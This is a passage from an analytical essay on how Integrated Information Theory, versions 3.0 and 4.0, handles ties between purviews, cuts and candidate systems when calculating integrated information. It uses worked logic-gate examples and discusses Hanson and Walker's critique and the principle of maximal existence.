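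Suppose a mechanism in Mary's brain has two irreducible repertoires, one producing red and the other blue. If both contribute to the same experience, Mary sees red and blue superposed in one place, which exclusion rules out. Moon thinks the two can't blend into purple either, because blending would require integration, which in IIT happens between mechanisms, not inside one. If the repertoires contribute to two experiences, red on the left of Mary's visual field and blue on the right, Moon expects the experiences to overlap because both depend on the same neurons, as when people with synaesthesia hear colours or see sounds. Since exclusion forbids both superposition and overlap, he concludes that each mechanism has one cause and one effect.

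The argument about two experiences is weak, because someone with synaesthesia has one experience that contains both a sound and a colour, not two overlapping experiences. The argument about one experience assumes that the experience can include only one of two repertoires from the same mechanism. But a cause-effect structure that contained two causes for one mechanism would still be one definite structure. Hanson and Walker's dilemma leaves out this third option, which would satisfy the axiom but require IIT to give up its postulate that each mechanism has only one cause.

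### What a tie-breaking rule would cost

In IIT, a rule for ties that selects the cause-effect structure also selects the experience, so it matters more than the conventions many theories rely on. Albantakis and colleagues themselves require that the quality and quantity of existence "must be observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary". Taking whichever purview the software found first clearly fails this requirement. A rule could meet it only if there were some reason to think that the selected purview is the real cause.

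A rule with such a reason behind it would complete the definition of Φ without contradicting any axiom, but IIT's axioms and existing postulates would no longer be enough to fix the measure. Hanson and Walker think this is a general weakness of theories that start from experience. IIT 2.0 compared probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while IIT 3.0 used the earth mover's distance, and it is hard to see how we could learn which is right by reflecting on experience. Hanson and Walker expect many measures to fit the axioms, so we would need experiments to choose between them. This weakens IIT, but less than the phrase "hard core" suggests. The postulates were never strict deductions from the axioms, so adding one more makes the theory less elegant but not inconsistent.

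### What IIT 4.0 calculates

In IIT 3.0, a system's Φ depends on its cause-effect structure, so the choice between tied purviews could determine whether Φ was zero or positive. IIT 4.0 first calculates a separate quantity, φs, for the system as a whole. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes this calculation. The system's current state specifies one past state and one future state of the whole system, and φs measures how much the system's weakest cut reduces its power to specify them. The complex is the set of elements with a higher φs than any overlapping set. IIT 4.0 calculates the mechanisms and purviews inside the complex only afterwards, so tied purviews no longer affect whether a system is conscious.

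The AND and OR gates from earlier now have a single φs value, which is zero when both are off. The AND gate takes its own state and the OR gate's as inputs, so while it is off it stays off whatever the OR gate does, and cutting the connection from the OR gate makes no difference. The three majority gates also have a φs of zero when all are off. If noise replaces one gate's signals to the other two, each of those still receives two "off" inputs and stays off. These answers are unique, but Hanson and Walker might not welcome them, since they counted a zero for the AND and OR gates against two of the earlier proposals.

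IIT 4.0 also replaces the earth mover's distance with a measure called intrinsic difference. For a future state, it gives

φ = p × log₂(p / q),

where p is the probability of that state given the present one, and q is its probability after the cut. The logarithm is large when the cut makes the state much less likely. The p in front lowers the score when several states are possible. For a past state, the logarithm compares how likely that state makes the present one before and after the cut, and the number in front is the probability of the past state given the present one.

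The new measure changes which purviews tie. In IIT 3.0, the AND gate A had three tied causes: A, B and AB. If A was off one step earlier, it is certain to be off now. Averaged over all four past states of the two gates, the chance is 3/4, and log₂(1 ÷ 3/4) is 0.415. Given that A is off now, the probability that it was off before is 2/3, so purview A scores 2/3 × 0.415, or 0.277, and purview B scores the same. For AB, three past states would each guarantee that A is off now, but each has a probability of 1/3, so the score is only 1/3 × 0.415, or 0.138. AB, which PyPhi used to choose, therefore no longer ties with the other two. A and B still tie because an AND gate's two inputs are interchangeable.

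Albantakis and colleagues say that intrinsic difference is the only measure with three properties that match their postulates. The measure is zero only when the system makes no difference, it rises when added units carry a signal and falls when they add only noise, and it applies to one specific state. This partly answers Hanson and Walker's complaint that the choice of measure is arbitrary, but it leaves open whether the axioms require those three properties.

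In IIT 4.0, once a complex has been identified, its Φ is the sum of the φ values of all its distinctions and relations. A distinction is a mechanism together with one cause and one effect, each a particular state of a purview. It counts only if those states are consistent with the past and future states identified for the whole system. The distinction's φ is the smaller of the cause's φ and the effect's φ. A relation links causes or effects that include the same units in the same state. Because IIT 4.0 no longer computes Φ by comparing an intact structure with a cut one, the same tie can't be broken differently before and after a cut.

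### Ties that affect the whole system

Ties can still occur at several points, and IIT 4.0 has a rule for each.

| What is tied | Rule |
|---|---|
| Past or future states of the whole system | Take the state with the highest φ, then the one that gives the highest Φ |
| Weakest cuts | Take the cut with the largest φs before normalization |
| Overlapping systems | Reject them all and take the next best system that is unique |
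| Purviews of one mechanism | Take the purview that gives the highest Φ |

Ties between states are sometimes harmless. Marshall and colleagues describe a network of four units, two of which follow the same rule, where two past states tie but give the same φs. In other networks, the choice between them matters a great deal. In one such network, two gates, A and B, are both on. A turns on if the two gates were in the same state one step earlier. B turns off only if A was off and B was on. The present state could have come from both gates being on or both being off, and these two past states tie.

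If we choose "both on" as the cause, cutting either connection between the gates halves the chance of reaching the present state, so φs is positive. If we choose "both off", B would turn on whatever A did, so cutting the connection from A to B changes nothing and φs is zero. Hanson and Walker found the same conflict in IIT 3.0, but here it arises at the level of the whole system. The rule resolves it by choosing "both on". Without the rule, IIT 4.0 wouldn't determine whether these gates form an integrated system.

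Ties between cuts also matter more in IIT 4.0 than in IIT 3.0, where tied cuts all gave the same φ. IIT 4.0 divides each cut's φs by the largest value possible for that cut, which equals the number of possible connections it severs. This prevents larger cuts from getting higher values merely because they sever more connections. The theory selects the cut with the lowest normalized value but reports that cut's φs before normalization, which can differ between tied cuts.

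One example is a pair of AND gates that each take input from both gates. When both are on, cutting one connection leaves a chance of 1/2 that both stay on, which gives a φs of 1. Cutting both connections leaves a chance of 1/4 and gives a φs of 2. Dividing by the number of connections cut gives 1 in both cases, so the cuts tie, and the rule selects the φs of 2. The photodiode, the only system with a single Φ in Hanson and Walker's test of IIT 3.0, has the same tie in IIT 4.0.

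At least one published value depends on this rule. Albantakis and colleagues report a φs of 1.74 for a ring of six slightly noisy units, each copying the one before it. The weakest cuts split the ring in half, in one direction or in both. A one-way cut severs one actual connection out of nine possible ones, and a two-way cut severs two out of eighteen, so the two cuts tie after normalization. Choosing the one-way cut would halve φs to about 0.87.

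When overlapping systems tie, Marshall and colleagues conclude that neither is definite, so the two exclude each other and the search continues without them. In the January 2023 preprint of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues cite Moon in support of this rule, which resembles his proposal to reject every tied purview. The rule has the odd consequence that a tiny change to a system can make it conscious. Suppose units A and B are exactly as integrated as units B and C, and more integrated than any other set. Neither pair is then conscious, but if we strengthen a connection between A and B very slightly, that pair becomes conscious.

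### What a tie between purviews can still change

In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues resolve ties between purviews by choosing the one that maximizes Φ for the whole structure, rather than following Moon and rejecting tied purviews. They expect this to be the purview with the most relations to other distinctions, which is typically a larger one. In the published article, they moved their treatment of ties to a supplement.

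The two AND gates form a complex, since their φs is 2 and a single gate can't score above 1. Gate A is on, which raises each gate's chance of being on at the next step from 1/4 to 1/2. As an effect purview, either gate alone therefore scores 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1/2. The two gates together score 1/4 × log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/16), which is also 1/2, so all three purviews tie. A has only one maximal cause, which is both gates being on, with a φ of 2. The distinction's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect scores, so it is 1/2 whichever effect we choose.

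The choice does change one of the relations. IIT 4.0 counts an overlap between a distinction's own cause and effect as a relation. The relation's φ is the distinction's φ multiplied by the share of the distinction's units that are in both the cause and the effect. The cause covers both gates, so the relation adds 1/2 to Φ if the effect also covers both, and 1/4 if it covers only one. Gate B has the same tie, so the choices can change Φ by up to 1/2 in total. The rule picks the purview containing both gates each time.

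Larger systems have far more relations that a tie could affect. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit lattice with only 27 distinctions but more than 1.5 million relations. Its Φ is 11,452, compared with 7.65 for the ring of six. Since each purview can take part in many relations, a tie in such a system could in principle change Φ considerably. The rule also requires more computation, because the best purview for one mechanism depends on which purviews the others have. Finding the highest Φ can mean comparing many of the combinations that PyPhi-Spectrum was built to explore.

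Two structures may still tie for the highest Φ. According to the preprint, such structures in highly symmetrical systems will generally be identical from the system's own perspective. This answer works well when the structures are mirror images, so that swapping the labels A and B turns one into the other. There is then no choice to make, because the structures differ only in their labels, which are part of our description and not of the system.

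But structures with equal totals can still differ. In the AND network, Φ is the same whether each gate's effect is on itself or on the other gate, and swapping the gates' labels doesn't turn one arrangement into the other. Both have a lower Φ than the arrangement in which each gate affects both, so the rule still selects a single structure here. If two different structures tied for the highest Φ in some other network, the rule wouldn't determine which one was the experience.

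### Where the rules come from

Most of these rules rely on what Albantakis and colleagues call the principle of maximal existence: "what exists is what exists the most". Under this principle, if several candidates could meet a requirement for existence, only the one that meets it to the greatest degree exists. The theory also uses the principle to select the system's past and future states, its borders and the size of its units, so it isn't an ad hoc response to ties.

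Still, the principle doesn't follow from the axioms. Under the exclusion axiom, an experience is definite, but it need not be the largest candidate. Albantakis and colleagues list the principle separately, among the theory's "ontological principles", and defend it as a good explanation. It is, in substance, the kind of additional postulate that Hanson and Walker said IIT would need.

Even with this principle, some of the rules look like choices. Albantakis and colleagues also have a principle of minimal existence, "nothing exists more than the least it exists", which is why they measure a system at its weakest cut. For the two AND gates, minimal existence would seem to support a φs of 1, but they use maximal existence to break ties between cuts, which gives 2. They could reply that minimal existence applies first, to identify the weakest cuts, and maximal existence can then decide between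 them. That order is reasonable, but neither principle requires it.

The theory also treats ties between systems differently from ties between purviews. It compares tied purviews by their Φ, but when two overlapping systems have the same φs, it rejects both. If what exists is what exists the most, it could compare the systems by their Φ too. A defender could say that Φ measures the content of a complex and so can't help decide what the complex is. But then it is unclear why Φ should decide which of two equally irreducible causes is real.

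The stated purpose of IIT 4.0 is to match the theory's formulas more closely to its axioms. It was not written as a reply to Hanson and Walker. In the preprint, Albantakis and colleagues cite the earlier version of Hanson and Walker's paper once, in a list of works on ties, and don't discuss the dilemma. In the published article, they list how to handle ties in symmetrical systems among the choices that "remain open to further evaluation".
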